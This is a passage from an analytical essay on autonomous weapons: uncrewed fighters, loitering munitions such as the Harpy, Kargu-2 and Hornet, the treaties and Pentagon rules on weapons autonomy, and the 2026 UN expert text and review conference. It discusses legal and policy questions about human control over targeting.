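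Supporters can reply that people also identify targets badly. Work cites an analysis of the war in Afghanistan in which misidentification accounted for about half of the civilian casualties caused by American forces. Human operators made most of those errors. Work expects AI to improve identification in air combat, which would be a strong reason to use it. But the analysis measured how often people fail, mostly in attacks on the ground. Comparing them with software would also require the software's error rate in similar engagements. Even if the software did better, the Air Force could use it to advise a pilot who still chose the target.

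The Pentagon's rules also suggest that approval for one step toward autonomy shouldn't carry over to the next. *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires a separate senior review for an autonomous weapon made by modifying a non-autonomous one. If a software update allowed a CCA to choose its own targets, this rule would probably apply, even if the aircraft had flown safely for years with a pilot approving every shot.

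### What the treaties allowed

There is also a legal argument for the continuity view. Work notes that the law of war neither specifically prohibits nor expressly approves autonomy in weapons. However, treaties have regulated weapons that act after leaving human control, and have sometimes permitted them on conditions.

An early example is the eighth Hague Convention of 1907, which deals mainly with naval mines but also forbids torpedoes that do not become harmless after missing their mark. Torpedoes could not then home in on a ship, so the delegates had no reason to consider which target a torpedo might find. They accepted that a crew loses control of the weapon at launch and restricted the danger it could pose afterwards.

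The Convention on Cluster Munitions, adopted in 2008, is more relevant here. It bans munitions that scatter small explosive submunitions, which can hit civilians over a wide area or lie unexploded for years. But its definition excludes munitions with certain features, including submunitions that can each detect and engage a single target object. The negotiators treated the ability to find a target as part of a safeguard against indiscriminate harm.

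| Treaty | What it leaves permitted | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Hague Convention VIII, 1907 | Torpedoes | They become harmless if they miss |
| Hague Convention VIII, 1907 | Unanchored contact mines | They become harmless within an hour of leaving the control of whoever laid them |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2008 | Munitions whose submunitions each detect and engage a single target object | There are fewer than ten submunitions; each weighs more than 4 kg and has electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation features |

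The cluster munitions treaty is the best legal evidence for continuity, because many states were willing to permit a weapon that finds an object by itself at the end of an attack. But the exemption has strict conditions, and the CBU-105, one of Work's main examples, would fail them because it releases 40 munitions. The United States has not joined the treaty, so it is not bound by the limit, but it can't cite the exemption as international approval of that bomb. A munition that meets the conditions is exempt only from this ban, and the rest of the law of war still applies to its use.

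Both treaties limit what a weapon can do after a person loses control of it, either by making it harmless or by restricting how many submunitions it can release. A comparable rule for an uncrewed fighter might limit where it could operate, how long it could fly or how many shots it could take without a new order. The treaties therefore provide some precedent for allowing uncrewed fighters under such limits, but very little for allowing them without limits.

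Supporters add that states already have a procedure for judging new weapons. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, requires each party to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party, but Work reports that the Pentagon requires a legal review of every weapon it develops. An uncrewed fighter would go through the same process as a missile.

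A weapon is not exempt from the law merely because it is new. But each government reviews its own weapons and often keeps the results secret. Legal approval of a missile also does not cover every aircraft that might launch it, because whether the missile is lawful depends partly on how a force expects to use it.

### Crootof's argument from practice

Rebecca Crootof, an American legal scholar, went further in *The Killer Robots Are Here* (2015). She argued that several states already used autonomous weapons, which she defined as weapons that can independently select and engage targets, using information they gather and limits set in advance by their programmers. Most writers at the time described such weapons as a future problem. She added that other states had raised few objections, and inferred from this practice that the weapons could not be inherently unlawful. She also inferred that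 governments were unlikely to ban weapons they already owned, though she still favoured international regulation.

Crootof's argument is hard to reconcile with that of Scharre and Horowitz, who classify nearly all homing missiles as semi-autonomous because a person has chosen the target. They say that autonomous weapons, with rare exceptions, did not yet exist. On their view, decades of missile use show that states accept weapons whose targets are chosen by people. If Crootof is right, states have also accepted some weapons that choose their own targets, but the evidence for this comes from a smaller and more specialised group of weapons.

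Scharre and Horowitz's research suggests that few such weapons were in service in 2015. The Harpy appeared to be the only loitering munition in service. Israel had sold it to Turkey, South Korea, India and China, so at least those governments evidently considered it acceptable to own. Russia and China also had the PMK-2, a sea mine that releases a torpedo when it detects a target. Several governments therefore bought or kept weapons that attack radars and vessels. This is relevant state practice, but it doesn't establish how they view an aircraft that could hunt over a wide area and fire several missiles.

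Other governments' silence is also hard to interpret, and it did not last. Since 2014 states have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations, in talks that led up to the treaty conference of November 2026. The Congressional Research Service reports that about 30 countries have called for a preemptive ban. But 58 states had endorsed an American-led political declaration on responsible military AI by November 2024. The declaration is not legally binding, and endorsing responsible use does not mean accepting an uncrewed fighter that selects its own targets.

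The practice Crootof describes therefore supports only the conclusion that selecting a target by machine does not make a weapon unlawful in every circumstance, since otherwise the Harpy would have been unlawful from the start. It does not establish whether a particular fighter can distinguish lawful targets where a commander wants to send it.

### The missing record of senior reviews

Those who argue that uncrewed fighters continue an accepted practice rely heavily on the Pentagon's discipline. The clearest test of that discipline would be the senior review that Directive 3000.09 requires for some autonomous weapons. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* calls the process "incredibly rigorous", but in 2019, seven years after the directive took effect, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that the department had not yet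 required any weapon to go through it.

Breaking Defense saw two possible explanations. One was that no proposed weapon had combined enough autonomy with enough potential to kill, which would mean the Pentagon had stayed within the directive's exemptions. The other was that any such weapon had received a waiver, which would mean the Pentagon had gone beyond those exemptions without the extra scrutiny. Human Rights Watch (2023) regards the power to waive the review as a significant loophole.

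Later statements are less informative. In January 2023 the Pentagon told groups campaigning against autonomous weapons that it could not comment on specific weapons. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (October 2023) reported that officials had repeatedly refused to say whether any such weapon had passed review. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service wrote that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States had or was developing lethal autonomous weapons.

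Congress should now receive more information than the public does. A law for the 2025 financial year requires an annual report through 2029 to the defence committees on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. A law for 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver. If those reports show completed reviews, the committees may be able to judge how strict the process is, but outsiders can't use them unless someone publishes the results.

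Fido, the Sidewinder, CAPTOR and the anti-ship Tomahawk all entered service before the directive existed, and most homing missiles and defensive guns are exempt from senior review, so their record can't show how officials would apply the review to an offensive weapon that selects its own targets. The CCA may not show this soon either. If a person chooses every target, as the Air Force promises, the aircraft is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review.

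The rules may also change before such a test occurs. Military Times' *Pentagon policy isn’t keeping pace with autonomous weapons, senators argue* (2026) reports that at a Senate hearing in May, Republican senator Joni Ernst said the Pentagon was combining AI-driven targeting with autonomous munitions faster than the directive's drafters had contemplated. The administration was seeking $55 billion for the Pentagon group that develops uncrewed vehicles and autonomous weapons, up from $225 million. Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, agreed that the policy "absolutely needs updating" and expected it to account for different levels of risk and to change more often.

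## The view that uncrewed fighters break with earlier weapons

Someone can accept almost all past homing missiles and still object to an uncrewed fighter that picks its own targets. On this view, a crew that fires a missile at a known ship or aircraft has already chosen the target, whereas a commander who sends out a machine to search leaves that choice to the machine. The ICRC, Human Rights Watch and the international campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots want binding rules for weapons that search for and choose their own targets.

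### A known target and a wide search

In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre compares the HARM missile with the Harpy loitering munition. A crew that launches a HARM has decided to destroy a particular radar, while one that launches a Harpy has decided to destroy whatever enemy radars the weapon finds over a large area in the next few hours, and need not know where any of them are. He counts only the Harpy as autonomous, because it is free to search for targets.

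Crews also have less incentive to do reconnaissance before launch when a weapon can search for targets itself. An uncrewed fighter would remove most of that incentive, because if it finds nothing, it can fly home with its missiles and try again the next day.

The area searched can also become very large. Suppose the uncrewed fighter in the earlier example, whose radar reaches 100 km across a 120-degree sector, flies straight at 250 metres a second for an hour. The sector is about 173 km across at its widest (2 × 100 × sin 60°), and the fighter travels 900 km, so its radar sweeps roughly 156,000 square kilometres, slightly more than the area of England and Wales. An airliner that was 900 km away at take-off could be in the middle of that area within the hour, so the commander could not know at take-off what the fighter would meet.

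### Judging an attack before anyone knows the target

The law of war requires attackers to judge whether an attack meets three rules. Distinction requires them to direct the attack at a military target and not at civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution requires them to do what is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and to call off the attack if they learn that it would be unlawful. The Turkish news site Anews explains that all three rules depend on facts about a target, a place and a time, which the operator of an autonomous weapon may not know.

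Imagine a commander orders an uncrewed fighter to attack any enemy military aircraft in an area for an hour. After 40 minutes it finds a transport plane. If the plane is over open sea, shooting it down endangers nobody below, but over a town the wreckage could kill dozens of people. The plane might be carrying ammunition, or it might be carrying prisoners of war from the commander's own side. Its crew might be trying to defect. A person deciding whether to attack that plane could consider whatever was known about it, but the commander gave the order before it appeared and could consider only what the fighter was likely to encounter.

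Whether a person has made the judgements the law requires depends largely on what counts as one attack. If the whole hour is a single attack, the commander can weigh the total expected harm against the total expected advantage, much as an artillery officer does for a barrage. If each missile launch is a separate attack, no person has made those judgements for any of them. The law does not clearly settle this. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions forbids bombarding several clearly separate military objectives in a town as if they were one. That suggests a limit on how much an officer can treat as one attack, but the rule applies only where civilians are concentrated.

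The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes to reduce the difficulty by limiting autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A civilian bus carrying soldiers is a military target only while it carries them, and may have gone back to carrying civilians by the time the weapon strikes. An airliner chartered to move troops would pose the same problem for an uncrewed fighter.

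The ICRC also wants a complete ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of unlawful attacks on civilians, the wounded or soldiers trying to surrender. Crewed jets carry people, but so do tanks and warships, which the ICRC would still let autonomous weapons attack. Its proposals would therefore apparently permit an uncrewed fighter to hunt enemy warplanes without a human order for each shot, as long as its users could predict and limit the effects. The ICRC still regards such a fighter as a different kind of weapon from most homing missiles.

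Stop Killer Robots (2025) also argues on moral grounds that no machine can recognise a human being as a human being or understand what it means to end a life, so people must make any decision to kill. The coalition wants to ban weapons that target people and weapons that people cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest. Taken literally, its moral principle would protect the pilot of an enemy jet as much as a soldier on foot, which goes further than a ban on weapons aimed at people. The coalition could reply that a weapon built to recognise aircraft targets the machine, though the pilot may still die.

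These groups also worry about what today's weapons will make acceptable later. In a joint statement that Human Rights Watch (2026) published four days before the November treaty conference, Carolyn Horn of Amnesty International urged states to act before autonomous weapons "become entrenched in military practice". If air forces spent ten or twenty years using fighters that choose targets, a later government could cite that practice as a customary precedent, as others now cite the homing missile.

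### Crootof on misleading comparisons

Rebecca Crootof, who argued in 2015 that states had already accepted some autonomous weapons, later questioned the use of precedents altogether. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Limits of Analogy* (2018), she examined four things lawyers might compare an autonomous weapon to: an ordinary weapon, a combatant, a child soldier and an animal used in war. She concluded that each comparison misrepresents something legally important.

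Comparing an autonomous weapon to an ordinary weapon understates its capacity to act independently. Lawyers who rely on it will ask whether the weapon is lawful and whether its user aimed it lawfully, but may miss the choices the weapon makes in between. The other three comparisons overstate its independence. A soldier, unlike an uncrewed fighter, can understand an order, refuse it and stand trial for obeying it. The child-soldier comparison looks more promising because it directs attention to the adults who put the child in combat, but a child still has a mind and interests of its own.

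Crootof also objected that all four comparisons are to a single body in one place, which makes it harder to imagine systems that take other forms. The Australian test of December 2025 supports her objection, because three aircraft shared the tasks involved in a single shot. Comparing the MQ-28 with a missile or a pilot would leave out most of that arrangement.

She concluded that states need new law to supplement the old. This is consistent with her 2015 article, since a weapon can be lawful in principle even if the existing rules fit it badly. Her argument is equally a problem for people who want to approve uncrewed fighters because they resemble missiles and for campaigners who rely on the image of a robot soldier. If no comparison is reliable, both sides have to argue from what a particular system does.

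### Limits, empty skies and a human order

Supporters of uncrewed fighters reply that a commander can limit the area, the time and the type of target. A fighter confined to a 50 km square for ten minutes and programmed to attack only one model of bomber is much more like a homing missile than one that roams for an hour. The ICRC largely accepts this and wants such limits to be compulsory.

Limits on area achieve less in the air than at sea because aircraft move so fast. An airliner flying at 250 metres a second covers 150 km in ten minutes, so any airliner within 150 km of the square could enter it before the order expired. The commander can check for airliners, since they broadcast their identity and air traffic controllers track them, but the check has to cover about 103,000 square kilometres, including the square itself, which is far more than the order covers.

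Another reply is that air combat usually takes place where there are few civilians. This is a good argument over an ocean or in closed airspace, but a single error can kill hundreds of people. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had mistaken for a fighter, killing 290 people. In January 2020 Iranian air defences shot down a Ukrainian airliner that had just left Tehran, killing 176. These cases show that airliners fly near fighting, and that a low risk of error for each shot may not be low enough. They don't show that software would do worse, because people decided to fire in both.

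The most direct reply is that the critics' objection, as they state it, does not apply to an uncrewed fighter that waits for a human order. If the US Air Force keeps its promise that a person will make every decision to fire, and that person chooses a particular aircraft as the target, the fighter is not an autonomous weapon under the ICRC and Human Rights Watch definitions.

Critics answer that the promise depends on software that the Air Force can change. The test team at Eglin requires its programs to request permission before they shoot, but an update could remove that requirement without altering the aircraft, so an outside inspector might not detect the change. This is a reason to regulate the capability early, but it does not show that the Air Force plans such a change or that current uncrewed fighters are unlawful. States have disagreed over whether a treaty should cover what a weapon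 can do or how its users operate it.

### The experts' text of September 2026

The main treaty talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, adopted in 1980, whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal. From 2024 to 2026 a group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the GGE on LAWS) met for 30 days under a Dutch chairman, Robert in den Bosch. Its task was to write "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be binding.

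The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (December 2025), a working draft, describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. It adds that a system can still qualify if a human sets the target's parameters. Under this description, a fighter that chose targets within what a US general has called "pilot-defined parameters" could be an autonomous weapon.

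The draft does not exclude any existing weapon by name and leaves "the possible exclusion of certain types of systems" to later talks. At the group's last session, which opened on 31 August 2026, delegates debated a general exception for a weapon sent against a specific target or group of targets that a person had determined. Germany acknowledged concerns that excluding "systems like fire-and-forget" would make the description too narrow, according to automatic transcripts of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Ireland called the exception a loophole, because the longer a weapon operates and the farther it travels, the less an operator can rely on the original assessment. Bangladesh wanted the text to say "group of specific targets", so that a human would have to determine each target in the group. The chairman said he had deliberately written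 "specific group of targets", according to the United Nations transcript of the opening meeting.

On 4 September, hours before the group adopted its report, in den Bosch said for the record how he understood the paragraph. In the United Nations transcript, he defines a specific group as one that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have determined, such as a particular formation. If they name only a class of targets and the system decides which objects in that class to attack, the exception does not apply. He also said that the description covers what a system can do, whatever its designers intended it for.

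His explanation would probably sort missiles and fighters as follows.

| Weapon and order | Who determines the target | Covered by the description? |
|---|---|---|
| AIM-120 fired at an aircraft the pilot has picked out | The pilot | Probably not |
| Drones sent after a tank formation an officer has identified | The officer, as a group | Probably not, even if the tanks have since scattered |
| Brimstone sent in radar mode to find any tank in an area | The missile, within a class | Yes |
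| Uncrewed fighter told to attack any enemy fighter in an area | The aircraft, within a class | Yes |
| Uncrewed fighter that waits for an order to fire at one aircraft | The pilot | Unclear if its software could also fire without the order |

The last case is unclear because the description depends on what a weapon can do, while the exception depends on what people did before the attack. Even an AIM-120 can lock on to an aircraft that nobody chose, so a test of capability alone might cover it. The agreed approach therefore exempts the usual way of using a homing missile but gives no blanket exemption to missiles already in service. The Pentagon's directive is similar in that it also treats an operator's choice of a specific target group as enough.

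The critics got a separate category for weapons that choose targets within a class, but not several of the restrictions they wanted on the use of those weapons. The ICRC complained in August that the chairman's draft had dropped the rule limiting targets to military objectives by nature and contained no ban on targeting people. According to the United Nations transcript, Chairman in den Bosch also removed a paragraph on 3 September that Austria described as dealing with manufacturing, among other things. Some delegations had rejected the word "shall" in it, and he feared that "should" would weaken existing duties.

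After the adoption, Austria called the result "quite below our expectations" and blamed last-minute changes by a few delegations. Panama regretted the loss of some guidance on applying human judgement and control in practice. Both spoke on 8 September at a preparatory meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, where France listed legal reviews of modified systems among the subjects missing from the report. The December draft had asked states to review any change that significantly affected how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, which would have included an update that let a fighter fire without human approval. The experts' text therefore does little to address the critics' concern about software.

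Turkey, whose company Baykar makes the Kizilelma uncrewed fighter, joined the consensus with reservations. It said that nothing in the text should require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use and that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding treaty.

### Russia and the United States

At the September preparatory meeting, Russia argued that existing international law applies fully to weapons that use AI. It saw no "convincing arguments for the need to introduce any preventive additional restrictions or prohibitions". It said human control was important for complying with the law, but wanted each state to decide the form of that control. Russia also said that autonomous weapons could have large advantages under the law of war. It wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion.

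The United States praised the group for describing what makes autonomous weapons "distinctive as compared to other types of weapons". This is a concession to the view that such weapons differ from earlier ones, but the United States does not conclude that they need new prohibitions. It asked for several more years of work on how existing law applies, with specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. Like France, it said the group had run out of time to cover the review of modified systems.

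Campaigners are more critical of both governments. In The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), the head of Stop Killer Robots accuses the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the September text. Lex International, a Geneva group that funds policy work, lists India and Israel alongside them as key opponents of treaty negotiations.

### The votes and the conference

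Support for a treaty was broad by then. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate from the experts' draft, 66 of them parties to the convention. In October the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. Anews reported that the ICRC counted 163 states behind that call. General Assembly resolutions on disarmament do not bind states, and the supporters could not outvote the other states in Geneva, where the convention's parties decide by consensus.

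The convention's review conference opened there on 16 November and ended in the early hours of 21 November. By its midpoint, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Russia dragged out the talks and the United States also declined to back binding rules, according to a Guardian report summarised in LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). The Ukrainian site adds that Ukraine, which uses highly automated drones against Russia, was among the states that supported a protocol or were willing to accept one.

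The parties agreed to let the expert group spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument on how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons. The conference's president said, in remarks published by the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak, that it chose the word "develop" because some delegations refused to accept "negotiate". He expected the work to clarify which weapons the law of war allows states to prohibit and which they can only regulate. In 2028 the group is to recommend the instrument's legal form, which could be a binding protocol.

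Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". The coalition had already named the General Assembly as another place to start negotiations. States could adopt a treaty there by majority vote, but it would bind only those that joined, and the governments building the most advanced uncrewed fighters might not join.

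## The view that earlier weapons had already weakened human control

Work's history of weapons that finish an attack alone can also support the opposite conclusion. In *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (2023), Ingvild Bode (University of Southern Denmark) and Tom Watts (then at Royal Holloway, University of London) agree that armed forces have been handing parts of an attack to machines for decades, but they think people have lost control in the process. They argue that armed forces got used to each reduction in control, and the standard of acceptable control fell without any government deciding to lower it.

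If this view is right, supporters of uncrewed fighters can't settle the argument by showing that these aircraft leave people as much control as existing weapons do, because existing weapons may already leave too little.

### How a habit becomes a standard

Many governments agree that people must keep some control over the use of force, but they have rarely specified how much. In *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, Bode (2025) argues that practice has determined how much. She distinguishes legal norms, which include treaties and political declarations, from social norms, which are shared ideas about appropriate behaviour that people seldom write down or debate in public.

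Air defence is her oldest example. In the 1960s armed forces feared that crews could not react in time to low-flying anti-ship missiles, so designers automated more of the work. Operators became supervisors, who might have nothing useful to do for long periods and then a couple of seconds to approve an attack. Other states bought similar systems, and SIPRI estimated in 2017 that 89 states operated air defences of some kind. As such systems spread, a few seconds of supervision could seem a normal amount of human control, even though operators' difficulties had contributed to the shooting down of airliners and friendly aircraft.

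*Practice-Based and Public-Deliberative Normativity* (Bode, 2023) traces the standard to the routine work of designing weapons, training people to use them and operating them. The people doing this work need not intend to change the rules of war. According to the European Research Council's *How AI is reshaping the rules of war*, a feature on Bode's research, a norm can influence how armed forces design and use weapons even if some people do not share it.

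On this view, control could shrink while a human stays in the loop. For example, the first generation of a hypothetical weapon might give its operator two minutes and a raw radar picture, the second 30 seconds and a labelled symbol, and the third ten seconds and a recommendation to fire. A person would approve every shot in all three cases, so the usual terms, such as "in the loop", would not distinguish between them.

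Horowitz objects to "meaningful human control" on the grounds that many existing weapons would fail the standard. This objection may be an example of the process Bode describes, in which existing weapons limit what states are willing to demand. But Horowitz may simply be right that the standard is unrealistic. It is hard to tell from Bode's account whether a standard has weakened or armed forces never met it.

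Bode describes a precedent set by custom, but she does not think custom makes a practice right. She wants governments to choose the standard for human control openly instead of inheriting it from decades of engineering and training.

### From the Harpy to the Switchblade

Bode and Watts focus on loitering munitions, which combine a reconnaissance drone's search with a homing missile's attack. How much control humans have depends largely on whether a person examines what the sensors find while the munition circles, before it dives into a target.

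Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) developed the Harpy in the 1980s and 1990s to destroy air-defence radars. Before launch, the crew sets the area and the radio frequencies that count as a target. The Harpy then homes in on the source of any matching transmission it detects, without an operator having to choose that particular radar. If the radar switches off, the Harpy can break off its attack and return to circling. It has no camera, so the crew can't use it to check for an ambulance parked beside the radar. IAI later developed a data link that lets an operator designate targets remotely, and Bode and Watts could not verify when forces had used the weapon in its autonomous mode.

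IAI unveiled a related weapon, the Harop, in 2009. It carries a daylight and infrared camera and flies by itself to a holding area. An operator then directs it towards a possible target, inspects the video, picks the object to attack and gives the order. The Harop follows that object and dives at it. If something changes on the ground, the operator can call off the attack and try again with the same munition.

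The American Switchblade 300 is a much smaller version of the same idea. It weighs about 2.5 kg, fits in a soldier's backpack and launches from a tube. The operator indicates what the camera should look at, and the onboard computer works out how to fly there. In *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, a submission to a British parliamentary inquiry, Watts notes that the manufacturer advertises object-recognition software and says operators must approve each strike.

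| | Harpy | Harop | Switchblade 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertised or reported flight time | Nine hours | Up to six hours | About 15 minutes |
| How it finds a target | Matches a radar signal to a profile | An operator inspects video | An operator inspects video, with help from software |
| Who or what picks the particular target | The munition | The operator | The operator |
| What can stop the attack | The radar switching off | The operator | The operator |

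### What Bode and Watts counted

For their 2023 study, Bode and Watts catalogued 24 loitering munitions from manufacturers in ten countries. Eight were Israeli and four were American. At least 16 states had acquired one or more of them. Bode and Watts chose the sample to include leading manufacturers, newer ones and weapons used in combat, so it was not random.

They recorded each munition's range, flight time, warhead and intended targets, as well as the tasks it automated and what its operator did. They used brochures, government press releases, news reports, earlier catalogues and social media, and preferred material from manufacturers and defence ministries when it was available. They also examined how forces had used loitering munitions in Libya, in the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh and in Ukraine.

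| Subject | What they found |
|---|---|
| Flight | All 24 munitions appear to automate some navigation |
| Target recognition | Public descriptions of at least eight mention software that recognises targets or objects |
| Operator | Most manufacturers advertise a human in the loop, and most of the munitions reportedly let an operator call off an attack |
| People as targets | 14 can carry a warhead designed for use against people |
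| Surroundings | Manufacturers advertise 18 for use in populated areas |
| Area and time | Munitions for use against people or armour have ranges of 5 to 50 km and can fly for between 15 minutes and six hours |

The change in targets is the most worrying finding. The radars that the Harpy attacks are usually military, but a person in a street may be a soldier, a civilian or someone trying to surrender, and a camera may not show which. A degree of automation that caused few mistakes against radars could therefore cause many more against people. The figures do not show how often such mistakes happen, because a munition designed to attack people may still need an operator to choose each target.

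A munition with a range of 5 km can strike anywhere in a circle of about 79 square kilometres, while a range of 50 km gives about 7,850. Bode and Watts argue that the larger area makes the place of the attack less predictable, since the crew may not know the target at launch. But if an operator examines the target on video before the dive, most of that uncertainty is gone before the munition strikes. Their argument applies fully only if the munition attacks without that check, or if the operator approves whatever it marks.

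They also report that many loitering munitions seem to have a "latent" ability to attack without human approval, meaning they have the technical parts to do so even if the manufacturer requires an operator's order. The chief executive of AeroVironment, which makes the Switchblade, said that the technology for a fully autonomous mission "pretty much exists today". The test programs at Eglin seem to have a similar latent ability.

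Bode wrote in 2025 that "most" loitering munitions appear to have this ability, but the catalogue does not clearly support that. Software that follows an object an operator has marked cannot necessarily find one by itself. The catalogue lists recognition software for eight of its 24 munitions. The Harpy and Taiwan's Chien Hsiang, which search for radar signals instead, bring the total to ten. The true number could be higher, because manufacturers keep many details secret.

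Public documents are also a poor guide to what happens in combat. Manufacturers may exaggerate autonomy to attract buyers and play it down to diplomats. Some weapons in the catalogue never entered service, including Britain's Fire Shadow, which the government cancelled at a reported loss of £95 million. Bode and Watts acknowledge that they "cannot claim to know whether these capabilities are used in practice". In his parliamentary evidence, Watts adds that outsiders generally can't determine whether a munition counts as an autonomous weapon, because they can't verify the operator's part in a strike.

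### Guidance after the radio link fails

In the war in Ukraine, both sides fly small first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers into a target while watching live video from the drone's camera. Jamming can cut the link before the drone reaches its target. In the summer of 2024, an unnamed Ukrainian official said that hit rates for manually controlled drones had fallen to between 30% and 50%, according to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*.

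Last-stage guidance is a way around the jamming because the drone can continue if its link to the pilot fails. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and software tracks it from one video frame to the next and steers the drone towards it. *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets* (Litnarovych, 2026) relays a report that the software works over the final several hundred metres. At an assumed 25 metres a second, a drone covers 500 metres in 20 seconds, so the pilot might be unable to call off the attack for about that long.

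This is more like a Sidewinder that has locked on before launch than a Harpy. The pilot has already made the decision and, for a few seconds, can't change it.

Ukraine adopted AI guidance quickly. In Breaking Defense (2025), the analyst Kateryna Bondar estimated that the military wanted it on at least half the drones it bought in 2025, up from 0.5%. That goal amounted to about a million drones, compared with roughly 10,000 before, although she cautioned that the earlier number might have been much higher. Her estimate does not show how many Ukraine received. Trench Art reports that FPV drones got AI guidance on a large scale from 2025, followed by longer-range, fixed-wing drones in 2026.

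Pilots disagree about how well it works. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), one described a 20 km strike on what appeared to be a Russian tank and said his unit "simply could not hit it" without the extra guidance. Another told Euromaidan Press that the systems his unit had tested were "still raw, unfinished tech" and struggled with vehicles moving over rough ground.

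The published hit rates are also hard to reconcile. Breaking Defense reported that an AI-guided drone was three or four times as likely to hit as a remotely controlled one. A hit rate can triple only if it starts at about 33% or less, and quadruple only if it starts at 25% or less. The claim is therefore consistent with the official's range of 30% to 50% only if the improvement was threefold and the starting rate was near the bottom of that range. The comparison may involve less experienced pilots or heavier jamming. The figures support the claim that guidance helps, but they can't establish by how much without the number of attempts and the conditions.

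None of this shows that the drones choose their own targets. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (early 2025) found that Ukraine's AI-equipped systems typically did not find, select and engage targets by themselves. A Ukrainian officer, Yaroslav Honchar, had claimed in October 2022 that Ukraine "already conducts fully robotic operations, without human intervention", but his remark did not specify which tasks the machines performed. The Ukrainian intelligence reports about Russia's V2U are more specific, although they come from the opposing side.

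Ukraine may since have gone further with the Hornet, a loitering munition made by the American company Perennial Autonomy. Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, cites a defence source who gave that figure for a three-month period and said most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting. That would mean more than 5,000 AI-guided strikes, or over 50 a day. The Hornet's optical system can reportedly detect, track and attack targets autonomously.

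These reports do not establish whether the operator or the software picked the targets. An operator may have marked each lorry on video before the software took over, or may have sent the Hornet along a road to find lorries by itself. The second would be much stronger evidence of a change in practice than anything in the 2023 catalogue. The Hornet's accuracy is also uncertain. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* repeats a figure of more than 80%, but that figure comes from a Russian Telegram channel that analyses Ukrainian drones.

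Ukraine's experience fits part of Bode's mechanism. Jamming gave the armed forces a practical reason to automate the last few hundred metres of flight, and within about two years this once rare feature was becoming standard equipment. Jamming would also be a reason to automate the search, since an operator who has lost the link can't mark a target. But that does not make automated search inevitable, and Ukrainian commanders may still want a person to choose targets.

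### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known claim that a loitering munition chose human targets comes from one paragraph in a report of more than 500 pages by a UN panel of experts in March 2021. The paragraph describes fighting in Libya a year earlier, when forces allied with the Tripoli government pursued retreating fighters loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that the fighters had been hunted down by remotely operated drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" and other loitering munitions.

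The Kargu-2 is a Turkish quadcopter that weighs 7 kg, carries a small explosive charge and can fly for 30 minutes. The panel said the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator. News reports described the incident as possibly the first attack on people by an autonomous weapon.

The paragraph does not establish that. As Bode and Watts point out, the panel did not state whether the Kargu-2 was in autonomous or manual mode, or whether its strikes killed anyone. Other aircraft took part in the same attacks, so the casualties the panel mentioned can't be attributed to the Kargu-2. The remark about data connectivity would also fit a drone that follows a target its pilot has marked. The panel did call the capability "fire, forget and find", which suggests that the weapon searches for its own target, but the phrase describes the weapon's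 capability more clearly than its use in these attacks.

STM, the manufacturer, denied the claim. Its chief executive said the drone could not select a target and attack unless an operator pushed a button. Before the UN report, however, STM had advertised "both autonomous and manual modes" and software that used deep learning. Bode and Watts think the company probably changed its description rather than the drone. Even the older advertising is ambiguous. A 2018 video described an autonomous attack on coordinates that the operator had entered, so a person would have chosen at least the place.

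STM had a commercial reason to advertise the Kargu-2's autonomy and a reputational reason to deny it afterwards, so neither the advertising nor the denial is strong evidence. The panel's paragraph justifies investigating the Kargu-2, but it is weak evidence that states have already accepted machines that choose which people to attack.

### Whether control has fallen

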